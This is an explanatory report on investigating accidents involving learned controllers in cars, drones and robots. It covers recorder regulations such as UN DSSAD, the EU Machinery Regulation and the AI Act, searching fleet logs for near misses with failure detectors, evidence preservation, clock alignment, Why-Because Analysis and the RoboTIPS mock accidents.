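In June 2026 the UN's vehicle regulation forum approved two texts that cover automated driving more broadly (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), but not drones or pavement robots. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries with other approval systems, such as the United States and Canada, which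 have to write its requirements into their own law. Bennett Jones expects Canada to update its standards in the coming years (*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

Neither text binds manufacturers everywhere yet. Regulation 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026).

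The new texts build on a set of DSSAD recommendations. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* summarises two kinds of data in them. The first is time-stamped events, as in Regulation 157. These now include the vehicle leaving the conditions for which its designers approved automated driving, such as a certain type of road or weather. The second is time-series data, which are repeated measurements around a trigger such as a collision. They include the vehicle's motion and sensor data.

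Images are the most important addition for an investigator. In the draft regulations, the table of time-series data had a blank entry for whether images were compulsory. A correction of April 2026, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), proposed making them mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in May the forum's working party on automated vehicles approved inserting the word "Mandatory". GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) confirms that the June version included the working party's changes, including changes to data recording.

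The adopted regulation therefore very probably requires images. The published summaries of the May and June changes omit the 7-second interval, so that figure is slightly less certain.

Fourteen seconds of video from the invented drone's camera would take up 387 MB raw but 7 MB compressed. Manufacturers therefore have a strong incentive to compress it, even though compression could lose details such as the thin branch.

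Investigators also need to be able to read the data. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to make DSSAD data retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard, whether the data is stored in the vehicle or elsewhere. The vehicle's display would show when automated driving was switched on and off, with access to the exact times subject to data protection rules. A police officer at the roadside could then check whether the person or the automated system was driving without the manufacturer's help.

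Crash protection for car recorders is still weaker than in aviation. Regulation 157 requires DSSAD data to survive standard crash tests, but battery fires can be much harsher. In February 2026 the UN's recorder group did not settle whether to require fire-resistant storage, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). The group intends to revisit data survival in EDRs, with a proposal planned for April 2027.

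### Should a near miss trigger recording?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that a DSSAD should also save data when a collision is imminent, even if none follows. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists the proposal alongside a position paper on the trigger, written by OICA, the international carmakers' association, and CLEPA, the European suppliers' association.

The proposed trigger is time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a car is 15 metres behind a lorry and closing at 10 metres per second, the time to collision is 1.5 seconds. With a threshold of 2 seconds, the recorder would save the episode even if the car braked in time.

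The Commission bases its case on learning from near misses before somebody gets hurt. In October 2026 it presented research on a dataset of ordinary driving that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that time to collision scored 0.832 for distinguishing crashes from normal driving, which means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 83 percent of the time. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored higher, at 0.883.

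That moderately supports time to collision as a warning sign, but doesn't show that it makes a good trigger. Normal driving is so much more common than danger that false alarms accumulate even at a low rate. Suppose a trigger fires wrongly once in every 1,000 minutes of driving, and the car drives for an hour a day. The recorder would save about 11 false alarms in six months. If it has room for only five episodes, the false alarms could overwrite a real near miss.

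In GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), the industry groups OICA and CLEPA argue that sudden braking is too sensitive a trigger for a recorder that has to keep its data for several months. They prefer triggers tied to a detected collision or to safety restraints. Their argument also applies to triggers based on time to collision, though a carefully chosen threshold, more storage or storage reserved for crashes would weaken it.

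Another weakness is that a car can calculate time to collision only for objects it has detected. If its software overlooks a cyclist and the car misses her by 10 centimetres, the recorder saves nothing. The invented drone has a similar problem. Its network outputs only thrust and rotation rates, so the drone could not calculate time to collision without a separate distance sensor or another program to estimate distances.

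Recording near misses still seems worthwhile, because crashes alone give investigators few cases to learn from. A recorder could combine several triggers and store a short entry for every alarm, keeping images only for the most serious. The UN group has postponed the question of near misses to a second phase of work. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group concluded at its March 2026 meeting that members first had to clarify what counts as a near miss and how recording one would improve safety.

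### China's standard and IEEE 1616.1

China moved earlier than the UN. Its mandatory standard GB 44497-2024 took effect in January 2026 and requires new models of cars, buses and lorries with automated driving systems to carry a DSSAD. Like the UN texts, it covers what is recorded and how the data is stored, retrieved and protected.

Supporters of IEEE 1616.1, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, put more emphasis on who can open or alter the record. In comments to NHTSA, an IEEE group warned that someone could use a car's diagnostic port to delete or copy data after a crash. The standard would lock the data with encrypted digital keys, but the owner and anyone with a legal right of access could still open it.

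The group asked NHTSA to include the standard in its EDR rule and drop the delay, but NHTSA went ahead with the delay. The security concern is reasonable, but encryption cannot make up for missing data. If a record shows only that the computer was driving, investigators cannot tell from it why the computer steered into a barrier, even if no one has tampered with the record.

### Logging duties for robots in the EU

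No rule comparable to those for the FDR or DSSAD applies to robots in general. The closest EU equivalent is the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027. It covers many industrial and service robots but not aircraft or ordinary road vehicles.

The regulation requires machinery to log interventions in its safety software and the versions of that software installed after sale, and to keep the log for five years after each installation. Some autonomous machinery whose software performs a safety function must also record data about safety-related decisions and keep them for a year. Both records are meant to demonstrate compliance to national authorities that make a reasoned request, so the family of the woman in Winfield and colleagues' fictional case could not simply ask for them.

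Because the recording duty is limited to safety functions, it could exclude the learned part of a controller. Suppose a neural network moves a robot arm and separate software stops the arm when a person comes close. The duty clearly covers the stopping software, but it may not cover the network, even if the network swung the arm towards the person.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act is broader but vaguer. It requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that companies can identify risks and monitor the systems in use. Companies must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Under a July 2026 amendment, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 for AI in listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

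Article 12 sets no sampling rate for robots and does not specifically require them to record camera images or network outputs, so companies and standards bodies will have to decide how much detail is enough. It does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own approval laws. Whether it applies to a particular robot depends on the robot's use and the product laws that cover it.

### What the rules leave out

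The main requirements compare as follows with the layers an investigator of a learned controller needs:

| Layer | Airliner FDR | Car EDR | UN DSSAD | EU Machinery Regulation and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images | No | No | Around a trigger, under Regulation 185 | Not specified |
| Exact network input | No | No | No | Not specified |
| Proposed command | Pilot's control inputs | Driver's accelerator and brake use | No general duty to store network outputs | Safety-related decisions of some machinery |
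| Vehicle motion | Last 25 hours | 5 seconds before a crash, rising to 20 in the US | Around a trigger, under Regulation 185 | Not specified |
| Who was in control | Autopilot status | Not in the US minimum | Yes | Not specified |
| Software version | No | No | Yes, under Regulation 157 | Safety software of machinery |
| Network weights and random seeds | No | No | No | Not specified |

A car with a damaged weights file could still report the approved software version. None of these rules appears to require a hash of the weights or to require the manufacturer to keep old weights.

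The missing network input is harder to replace. DSSAD images may come from one camera, while the network combines images from several, so rerunning the network on the stored images may not reproduce its original command.

The DSSAD guidance also reflects an older design, in which one program detects objects and another plans a path around them. The UN group agreed on definitions for "detected objects" in February 2026. A single network that converts images directly into steering may never produce a list of objects, so its manufacturer might have to add a program that creates one for the recorder. Like the reason field in the ethical black box, that list might not reflect what influenced the network.

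In an October 2026 paper, Japan warned the UN group on automated driving that end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does the whole driving task, make accidents harder to reproduce and their root causes harder to find. Japan proposed that the group first identify the issues, then discuss possible requirements, and finally draft amendments. A successor group is due to take over the DSSAD work and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals, so for the next few years manufacturers will probably decide whether to record model weights and exact inputs.

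## Finding the unsafe episodes in a fleet's logs

Near misses are easier to overlook than crashes, which can be found without special software. A drone that misses a branch by 10 centimetres still delivers its parcel on time, and its log is stored among thousands of others. Onboard triggers save recordings of some of these episodes. A company that keeps whole logs can also search them after landing, using slower software and rules devised after the flight.

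Suppose the invented drone belongs to a company that makes 10,000 flights a month, with an average of one crash and 19 near misses. The company then installs new network weights that double both risks. Crashes alone would probably not reveal the problem for months. The first month could pass without a crash (a 14 percent chance), and even two crashes would be weak evidence, because the old weights would cause two or more in about a quarter of all months. But near misses would usually number between 10 and 28 a month under the old weights, so a jump to 38 would stand out immediately.

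Reducing near misses helps prevent crashes only if near misses and crashes share causes. If most near misses involve thin branches and most crashes involve failing batteries, fewer near misses won't mean fewer crashes.

### How airlines search routine flights

Airlines run programmes called flight operational quality assurance (FOQA) to search ordinary flights for warning signs. *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes a procedure that a robot company could largely copy.

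The data usually come from a quick access recorder. Some of these recorders store over 2,000 parameters and sample them much more often than the flight data recorder does. Airline staff collect the data every 3 to 20 days, or the aircraft sends them wirelessly. Software on the ground then looks for exceedances, which are moments when a measurement crosses a limit the airline has chosen. One example is a descent faster than 1,000 feet per minute (5 metres per second) during the approach to landing.

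A limit can have several levels. In the FAA's example, the airline counts every flight that rolls more than 45 degrees and watches for trends. At 60 degrees, it may also contact the crew or investigate that flight in detail.

Analysts next check whether each exceedance is genuine, because a sensor may be faulty or there may be a harmless explanation. For example, an aircraft that switches to a parallel runway during its approach will appear to have strayed off course. A team that includes pilots reviews the genuine events, recommends corrections such as new training or procedures, and monitors whether they work.

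The FAA reports that grouped data have been more useful than detailed data from a single flight for finding the root causes of systemic problems. If every type of aircraft descends too fast at one airport, the airport's procedures may be the cause. If only one type does so, the cause is more likely to be the aircraft or its crews' training. The drone company could likewise group its near misses by weights version, street and wind speed.

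Airlines also record a few measurements from every flight, even those that crossed no limit. One is the highest speed on final approach. These measurements can reveal a gradual change before anything goes wrong. If the drones' typical clearance from obstacles fell from 3 metres to 2 after an update, the company would have reason to worry even if no drone had yet come within 1 metre.

Pilots have reason to dislike such monitoring, so FOQA comes with confidentiality terms. The software hides the crew's identity from analysts. Only a gatekeeper, typically a pilot chosen by the pilots' association, can look it up, and only for a limited time. The airline needs the gatekeeper's agreement before anyone contacts the crew.

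The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), a federal rule, bars the agency from using data from an approved programme to penalise the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The law also protects the data from public disclosure. In return, the airline must share trends with the FAA and correct the problems it finds, or it can lose its approval. Participation is voluntary. The FAA's 2026 statement *Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Program* reports that 57 operators had a programme and four more were awaiting approval.

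Remote operators have careers to protect, and companies may be reluctant to search for evidence that a regulator or a court could use against them. Confidentiality protections for robot logs would probably make such searches more common, but they would also keep some information from the public, including people who live under the flight path.

### Limits and temporal logic

The simplest search of robot logs uses fixed limits. Engineers choose a quantity, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, the force on a robot arm or the time to collision, and list every episode in which it crosses the limit.

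Fixed limits don't account for context. A robot arm with a limit of 50 newtons might exceed it by hitting a person or by opening a stiff drawer. If the drone company flagged every flight in which the time to collision fell below 2 seconds, it would flag almost all of them. A drone flying towards a house at 12 metres per second crosses that limit 24 metres from the wall, even if it then turns the corner as planned.

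Signal temporal logic is a formal language for more selective rules. It combines limits with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Software can then calculate a flight's robustness, which is the margin by which the flight kept or broke a rule. For the rule "always stay at least 1 metre from obstacles", the robustness ρ is

ρ = min over t of (d(t) − 1)

where d(t) is the distance to the nearest obstacle, in metres, at time t. A flight whose closest approach is 3 metres has a robustness of 2. One that misses a branch by 10 centimetres has a robustness of −0.9. Any negative value means that the flight broke the rule, so sorting the flights by robustness puts the worst violations first.

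A rule can also require a response, for example "whenever an obstacle is less than 5 metres away, slow to below 4 metres per second within half a second". This rule would flag a drone that keeps going but not one that brakes in time, which no single limit on distance or speed could do.

*ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) used such rules to assess networks that drove in a Mario Kart video game and steered a small wheeled robot. The method needs only a record of the machine's behaviour, so a regulator could use it without access to the network. It summarises many runs by the sum of the robustness values, the lowest value and the average value among violations.

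The lowest value matters most in a search for near misses. If nine flights each have a robustness of 4 and a tenth has −0.9, the sum is 35.1, which looks healthy. The sum can also improve when the lowest value does not. When Sakano and colleagues retrained their networks, the sum improved for all six rules, but the worst violation became milder for only three.

Robustness values from different rules aren't comparable, because being half a metre too close and going half a metre per second too fast are not equally dangerous. Someone still has to decide which rules matter most. The rules also need distances, which the company would have to estimate from the drone's recorded video.

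### Human takeovers

A remote operator who takes control may have seen a danger that no rule describes. Takeovers are also easy to find because the autopilot already logs them.

Operator takeovers give an incomplete list of unsafe episodes. An operator who supervises 20 drones can't watch them all closely, and would have only half a second to react to a branch 6 metres ahead. Operators also take over for harmless reasons, such as a customer's dog on the landing spot. If the company criticises them for unnecessary takeovers, they may hesitate when one is needed.

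After a takeover, the log also can't show for certain what would have happened without it. The drone might have turned away by itself a moment later, and the network's recorded proposals may indicate whether it was about to.

### Detectors that use the network's own signals

A controller's outputs and internal activations (the numbers its layers compute from each input) may contain signs of trouble before the robot or drone crosses any limit. Several recent studies have turned these signs into a failure score.

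*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) combines two scores. The first measures how unfamiliar the observation is. A small network learns, from successful runs only, to copy the outputs of another network with fixed random weights. Their outputs tend to differ more when the observation is unfamiliar.

The second score measures how scattered the controller's proposals are. The software samples many action chunks for the same observation. If half go left around a post and half go right, they differ widely but fall into two clear groups, which is normal. If they point in all directions, the score rises. The detector raises an alarm only if both scores are high over a short period.

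*SAFE* (2025) instead uses activations from the last layer of a VLA. It reports that activations from failing runs tend to cluster together, even when the runs come from different tasks. It trains a small network on successful and failed runs to produce a failure score that is intended to work on new tasks too.

The training labels cover whole runs, so if a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, the good grasp is also labelled a failure. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore train their detector to score the worst moment of a failed run higher than the worst moment of a successful one. They also treat the sharpest rise in the score as the start of the failure, and train the detector to give higher scores after that point than before it. This gives an investigator an approximate starting time as well as an alarm.

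The studies report different measures. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing gives 0.5 on both.

| Study | Robots and tasks | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues | Three simulated tasks; a real arm folding a rope; a real mobile robot pushing a chair | Caught 91% of failures but flagged 35% of successes, a balanced accuracy of 0.78 |
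| *SAFE* | VLAs in two simulators; a real arm with 13 tasks | Ranking score of 0.78 on new simulated tasks, against 0.74 for the best alternative |
| Park and colleagues | VLAs in two simulators; a real arm with two groups of tasks | Balanced accuracy of 0.91 and 0.97 on new real tasks, and 0.71 to 0.89 on new simulated ones |

Park and colleagues have the most impressive results, especially on the real arm, where *SAFE* scored 0.80 and 0.88 in their comparison. But on new tasks in one simulator, a much simpler method that compares activations with those from earlier runs scored 0.70, nearly matching their 0.71.

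A more serious limitation is that these detectors detect failed tasks rather than danger. They count a robot that harmlessly fails to stack a block as a failure, but not one that nearly hits somebody before stacking it. Some detectors may also depend on the length of the run. Römer and colleagues found that scores added up over a whole run identified failures mainly because failed runs lasted longer, but a crash usually makes a flight shorter. The drone company would need to train and test its detector on unsafe flights, not just on late or undelivered parcels.

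Searching logs is easier than monitoring a robot live in one respect, because the analysis can be slow. In *SAFE*, drawing ten proposals instead of one made the VLAs 1.5 to 2.2 times slower, which is a serious drawback on a moving robot but not on an office computer. If the drone did not log its activations, engineers can calculate them later by running the same weights on the exact same images.

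Another option is a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in words. Park and colleagues tested one that took 2.3 seconds per step and had a balanced accuracy of only 0.71, while their own detector took a thousandth of a second per step. At 2.3 seconds per image, checking one image per second of a ten-minute flight would take 23 minutes. That is too slow for 10,000 flights on one computer, but manageable for a shortlist.

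Such models are more promising for failures in which the robot smoothly does the wrong thing, and its forces and movements might look normal. In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) trained one to check whether a recorded run matched its instruction. They made examples of failure by pairing successful recordings with the wrong instruction, such as "lift the blue block" for a robot that lifted the red one. The model was right 90 percent of the time in simulation and 74 percent on real recordings.

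### Setting the threshold

A failure score counts as an alert when it exceeds a threshold. All three studies in the table set this threshold with conformal prediction, which needs only successful episodes.

Suppose the drone company takes 99 successful flights and notes the highest failure score in each. It sets the threshold at the fifth-highest of these 99 values. The highest score from a new successful flight under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 5 percent chance of landing in the top five and causing a false alert. The studies also use thresholds that change during a run, because normal scores vary with the stage of the task, but the reasoning is similar.

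The number of successful flights limits how low a false-alarm rate can be guaranteed. With 10 flights, even a threshold set at their highest value guarantees only that the rate is at most 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. Römer and colleagues had 10 successful runs for each of their real tasks. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 1 percent requires at least 99 successful flights, and 0.1 percent requires at least 999.

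The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change. If the company calibrates its detector in summer, bare winter branches may raise the scores of safe flights. New network weights can change the activations completely, so the detector needs recalibrating after each update. Testing a detector on new tasks, as *SAFE* does, also makes the assumption of unchanged conditions less likely to hold.

A failure detector's false-alarm rate can be much higher in practice than its target. Römer and colleagues aimed for 1 to 10 percent, but their best-performing version, whose threshold has no formal guarantee, flagged 35 percent of successful runs. A version with a guarantee flagged 16 percent and caught only 72 percent of failures. Many of the test runs took place in deliberately altered scenes, which the guarantee does not cover.

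Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only false alarms on successful flights, so a detector that never raises an alert would satisfy it while missing every failure. The company should also check its 99 flights for near misses. If several drones delivered their parcels after almost hitting a tree, their high scores could raise the threshold enough that the detector misses similar flights in future.

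### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the drone company has a good detector that catches 90 percent of unsafe flights and raises false alarms on 5 percent of safe ones. It flags 18 of the month's 20 unsafe flights and 499 of the 9,980 safe ones, so only 3.5 percent of its 517 alerts are real.

The same detector would look far better in a laboratory, but only because failures are much more common there. The real-robot tests in *SAFE* used 30 successful and 30 failed runs per task. On those runs, the detector would raise 27 true alerts and one or two false ones, so about 95 percent of its alerts would be real.

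The false-alarm rate therefore matters more than a few extra points of sensitivity:

| Unsafe flights caught | False alarms among safe flights | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 18 | 50 | 26% |
| 90% | 5% | 18 | 499 | 3.5% |
| 72% | 16% | 14 | 1,597 | 0.9% |
| 91% | 35% | 18 | 3,493 | 0.5% |

The last two rows use the rates that Römer and colleagues measured on robot tasks, and rates for drones may differ greatly. Park and colleagues set their thresholds to allow false-alarm rates of 15 to 25 percent. That may be tolerable when a robot can pause and ask for help, but it would leave anyone searching a fleet's logs with too many false alarms to review.

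A list of alerts is still useful when only 3.5 percent of them are real. If a reviewer needs six minutes per flight, checking all 10,000 flights would take 1,000 hours, while checking only the flagged flights takes 52 hours and finds 18 of the 20 unsafe ones.

A second detector could shorten the list further. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, keeping only the episodes both flag would leave 16 true alerts and 25 false ones. Real detectors are rarely independent, though. For example, low sun in the camera might cause both to flag a safe flight.

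### Ranking alerts and sampling the rest

Reviewers can work through the 517 alerts from highest score to lowest and stop when they run out of time. This works well if the unsafe flights are near the top.

A ranking score of 0.78, the figure for *SAFE* on new simulated tasks, would not be enough. At that score, an average of 22 percent of safe flights rank above a randomly chosen unsafe one, which is about 2,200 of the 9,980 safe flights. Some unsafe flights might still be near the top, so the company should measure how many appear in the first hundred or so rather than rely on an overall score.

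The company also needs to look at flights without an alert, since otherwise it will never learn what the detector misses. In the example, two of the 9,483 unflagged flights are unsafe. A random sample of 500 has only about a 10 percent chance of including either.

The sample is mainly meant to test the claim that the detector catches 90 percent of unsafe flights. Finding no unsafe flights in a sample of 500 is weak evidence for that claim. If 55 of the unflagged flights were unsafe, a sample of that size would still miss all of them about one time in 20. In that case, the detector would have caught only 18 of 73 unsafe flights, or 25 percent. To rule out more than about ten missed flights with the same confidence, reviewers would have to check roughly 2,500 flights. A small company could spread that work over several months, as long as it doesn't change the network or the detector during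 that time.

Reviewers can use their time better by sampling some groups of flights more heavily. They might check one in five of the 500 flights just below the threshold and one in 30 of the rest, about 400 flights in all. To estimate the total number missed, they would count each unsafe flight from the first group as five and each from the second as 30. Unsafe flights will be rare in the second group, but it is worth sampling because that is where reviewers would find a kind of failure that neither the rules nor the detector can recognise.

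## Securing the evidence and building the timeline

After a company learns that a flight went wrong, it has to protect the data before anyone tries to interpret them. The invented drone is lying under the tree with its battery still connected, so its recorder may still be running. If it is, and the collision didn't trigger a save, another minute of recording will overwrite the raw images from the last minute of flight.

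### The first hours

Once the site is safe, the first step is to stop the drone from overwriting its data. Disconnecting the battery does that, but it also erases anything still in RAM, so a technician who can access the drone's computer should save the recent images first. Nobody should switch the drone back on to test it, because the autopilot could start a new log and delete an old one to make room. The company also has to suspend automatic deletion on its servers and automatic updates to the drone, which could replace the weights under investigation.

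Next, the technician copies the whole memory card, not just the files in its folders. A deleted log often stays on a card until new data replace it, so a full copy may contain logs of flights that the folders no longer list. An adapter that blocks writing keeps the technician's laptop from altering the card. The technician then computes hashes of the card's contents and the copy. If the two match, the copy is exact, and investigators can work on it and leave the original alone.

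A hash reveals changes made to a log after the hash was computed, but not earlier ones. It also proves little if the company holds the only record of it, since the company could alter the log and compute a new hash. Sending the hash to an insurer or regulator on the day of the accident takes almost no effort and makes later tampering detectable.

Next, the technician should copy the weights, software and settings from both the drone and the company's archive. Comparing the hashes of the two copies directly tests one of the five explanations, because a difference in the weights would mean the drone was running a damaged file or the wrong version. Even if the weights match, the approved version may have been poor at avoiding branches. The company should also keep the drone's computer, since the same weights can give slightly different outputs on another processor.

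Some evidence was never on the drone. The remote operator's computer may hold the video and warnings she saw, and the company's servers hold the flight plan and the history of updates. A resident's doorbell camera may have filmed the crash. *What could possibly go wrong?* raises the similar question of where a care robot ends if it relies on sensors around a smart home. It seems safest to save the records of every system that exchanged data with the machine and decide later which ones matter.

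Finally, the investigator lists what is missing and, where possible, why. Sometimes the accident itself causes the gap. When an engine tore off American Airlines Flight 191 in 1979, the cockpit voice recorder lost power and missed the last 31 seconds of the flight. Other gaps begin before the accident. After a Galaxy Airlines crash in 1985, investigators found that the flight data recorder's tape had run out 117 operating hours earlier. If the drone's log is missing a second of data, logs from its previous flights may show whether the recorder was already faulty.

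### Aligning the clocks

The drone's flight controller and camera computer have separate clocks. The flight controller's log shows the gust as a sudden sideways acceleration 1.50 seconds before the impact. The camera computer's log shows the network commanding the turn 1.46 seconds before the impact. If the clocks agree, the gust came 40 milliseconds before the command.

But if the camera computer's clock was 80 milliseconds ahead, the turn came at −1.54 seconds on the flight controller's clock, 40 milliseconds before the gust, so the gust can't have caused it. At 12 metres per second, the drone covers 0.96 metres in those 80 milliseconds.

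The same offset affects the late-frame explanation. Suppose the planned path required the drone to start turning at −1.56 seconds. If the clocks agree, it turned 100 milliseconds late, which took it 1.2 metres wide of its path. The gust pushed it another metre, and it hit a branch 1.5 metres from the path. But if the camera computer's clock was 80 milliseconds ahead, the turn was only 20 milliseconds late, which accounts for 24 centimetres. With the gust, the drone would have been 1.24 metres off its path and should have missed the branch by 26 centimetres. The investigator would then have to look for another cause, such as a changed setting that weakened the turn.

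The two computers can measure the offset during flight by exchanging messages. The camera computer sends a message at time t₁ on its own clock. The flight controller receives it at t₂ and replies at t₃, both on its clock, and the camera computer receives the reply at t₄. The flight controller's clock is then ahead by

θ = ((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)) / 2

If the four times are 100.000, 100.003, 100.004 and 100.007 seconds, θ is zero. The messages spent a total of 6 milliseconds in transit, so the estimate can be wrong by at most half of that, or 3 milliseconds. If the camera computer's clock were 80 milliseconds ahead, the flight controller would have logged 99.923 and 99.924 instead of 100.003 and 100.004, and θ would be −80 milliseconds.

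If nobody logged such messages, the investigator can estimate the offset from the drone's turns, which appear both in the gyroscope record and as motion across the camera images. The offset is the time shift that lines up the turns in the two records. A single sudden movement gives only a rough estimate, because the images are 33 milliseconds apart, but using the turns from a whole flight can narrow it considerably.

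The offset can also change. A clock that runs fast by 20 parts per million gains 72 milliseconds in an hour, so an offset measured in a workshop the next day is less reliable than one measured near the time of the crash. The investigator should keep the original timestamps and add the corrected times in a separate column, with their margin of error. If the margin is larger than the 40 milliseconds between the gust and the turn, the timeline should list their order as unknown.

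Even a reliable order of events does not establish a cause. In 40 milliseconds, the camera takes only one or two images, and a gust that pushes the drone sideways at 2 metres per second moves it only 8 centimetres. The network would have had very little to react to, so the turn was probably not a response to the gust, even if the gust came first.

### Why-Because Analysis

Winfield and colleagues proposed in 2020 that investigators of robot accidents use Why-Because Analysis to get from a timeline to causes. Sanders, in *Why-Because Analysis*, describes its result as a graph in which each node is a causal factor and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. The arrows can't form a loop, but a controller's commands and sensor readings influence each other, so the graph needs a separate node for each moment, such as "turn command at −1.46 seconds".

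The investigator starts with a list of facts, picks the one that constitutes the accident, and works backwards, drawing arrows from causes to effects. Every arrow from A to B has to pass the counterfactual test. A is a necessary causal factor of B only if B could not have happened in the same situation without A. RVS, the research group at Bielefeld University that teaches the method, traces the test to the philosopher David Lewis, who proposed it in 1973 and credited David Hume.

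Accident reports often contain this kind of reasoning without a graph. Ruiz-Tagle, a researcher at the University of Maryland, notes that the report on Asiana Airlines Flight 214 implied that the crash would not have happened if the pilots had had enough training.

*An Example of Why-Because Analysis* applies the test to an Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993. The aircraft touched down so lightly that its left landing gear did not compress enough, and the computer held back the spoilers and reverse thrust for nine seconds. The aircraft hit an earth bank, and one of the pilots died when he struck part of the cockpit. He would not have died if he had not struck the cockpit, and he would not have struck it if the aircraft had not hit the bank, so both arrows stay. An accident typically involves 20 to 150 relevant facts, and the investigator runs two to ten times as many tests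 as there are facts.

Suppose the drone's two clocks did agree, and its log shows that the images reached the network 100 milliseconds late. A small graph would then contain these arrows:

| Effect | Necessary causal factors | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|
| Rotor hits branch | Drone is 2.2 metres off its path; path passes 1.5 metres from the branch | On its path, the drone clears the branch. With the path 3 metres away, it clears it by 80 centimetres. |
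| Drone is 2.2 metres off its path | Drone turns 100 milliseconds late; gust pushes it 1 metre | Without the late turn, it is 1 metre off. Without the gust, it is 1.2 metres off. |
| Drone turns late | Images reach the network late | With punctual images, the network turns on time. |
| Gust pushes the drone | Wind is gusty; company rules allow flights in such wind | In still air, nothing pushes it. Under a stricter rule, it stays on the ground. |

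The third row is the least certain because what the network would have done if the images had arrived on time can't be calculated. It can only be determined by rerunning the network.

Sanders also describes a causal sufficiency test, which guards against missing factors by checking whether the listed causes together make the effect inevitable. The first row would fail this test if it named only the drone's deviation, because a drone 2.2 metres off its path is harmless if nothing is in the way. Adding the path's position as a cause directs attention to whoever chose a clearance of 1.5 metres.

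The investigator also has to decide where to stop tracing causes. Ladkin (2012), in *Root Cause Analysis*, defines a root cause as a necessary causal factor with no earlier cause in the graph, according to an explicit stopping rule. By that definition, the gusty wind is a root cause, unless root causes must also be correctable.

The counterfactual test misses both causes when either one alone would have been enough. If the path had passed only 90 centimetres from the branch, either the late turn or the gust alone would have caused the collision. Neither would count as necessary, though together they explain the crash, so the investigator would have to test the two together.

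Something similar happens in the fictional care-robot case, which Winfield and colleagues work through in full. A woman named Rose falls from a chair while reaching for a cupboard. The robot is too far away to hear her, disinfectant has damaged its sensors, and it has lost its wireless connection to the hub that links the home's devices. Rose has also forgotten her alarm bracelet, but it relies on the same hub and would not have worked anyway. Under a strict application of the test, the forgotten bracelet is therefore not a cause. Winfield and colleagues still recommend that the robot remind her to wear it, which is sensible because the hub may be working the next time she falls. Their first recommendation is a backup connection for the robot.

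Ladkin (2005) writes in *Checking and Comparison of WB-Graphs* that the method is claimed to be objective, in the sense that different groups will reach more or less the same causal conclusions unless they include different facts. He adds that testing this claim requires a way to compare their graphs. The exception for differing facts is a large one for learned controllers, because an investigator with no record of the network's inputs will probably omit them.

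### The RoboTIPS mock accidents

RoboTIPS, a British research project that began in 2019, tested investigation methods by staging accidents with real robots. The first was based on Rose's fall. At a pilot in Bristol in April 2022, five volunteers played the injured resident, a neighbour, a paramedic, a cleaner and a house manager, while a humanoid robot called Pepper moved around aimlessly. Only the volunteer playing the resident knew the full plot. Two investigators from Oxford, who had not been told the plot, inspected the robot and the scene, interviewed everyone and examined the data from the ethical black box.

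In the blog post *Our first mock social robot accident and investigation*, Alan Winfield (2022) reports that the two investigators correctly deduced the robot's role, even though the witnesses were not always reliable. RoboTIPS (2025) reports the same success for the full mock investigation in July 2022, conducted by specialists in accident investigation and robot safety. Neither Winfield nor RoboTIPS says which conclusions depended on the log, so their accounts are weak evidence of how much the log helped.

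The second case, in June 2023, concerned a girl who had become emotionally dependent on a robot dog. A software virus had changed the dog's behaviour, which added to her distress. The team staged only the investigation and did not act out the harm to the child, partly for ethical reasons. The investigators found the cause of the dog's misbehaviour from witness accounts and the recorded data.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account. In February 2024, a volunteer playing a warehouse worker called Paul wore a powered exoskeleton to help him lift boxes. In the scenario, Paul scuffled with his supervisor, Mike, who fell and hurt his back. Paul then went back to work alone against his manager's advice, and a box fell on his face. He said the exoskeleton had stopped responding, but the manager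 thought he had been too upset to control it properly.

The exoskeleton's recorder was designed to store 12 values every second, covering the muscle sensors, the resulting decisions, and each elbow's position, torque and temperature. Every value dropped to zero at the time of Paul's accident, which supported his account over the manager's. The organisers had disconnected the exoskeleton as part of the scenario. The investigators correctly concluded that it had lost power, and recommended a fail-safe to prevent it from freezing under load if the power failed.

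The log was less helpful with the scuffle. Mike said that Paul had pushed him, and Paul denied it. The data showed no arm movement at that time, but an unplanned fault had kept the muscle-sensor readings out of the log, so the investigators could not be confident. The sampling rate may also have been too low to capture a shove, which can last less than a second.

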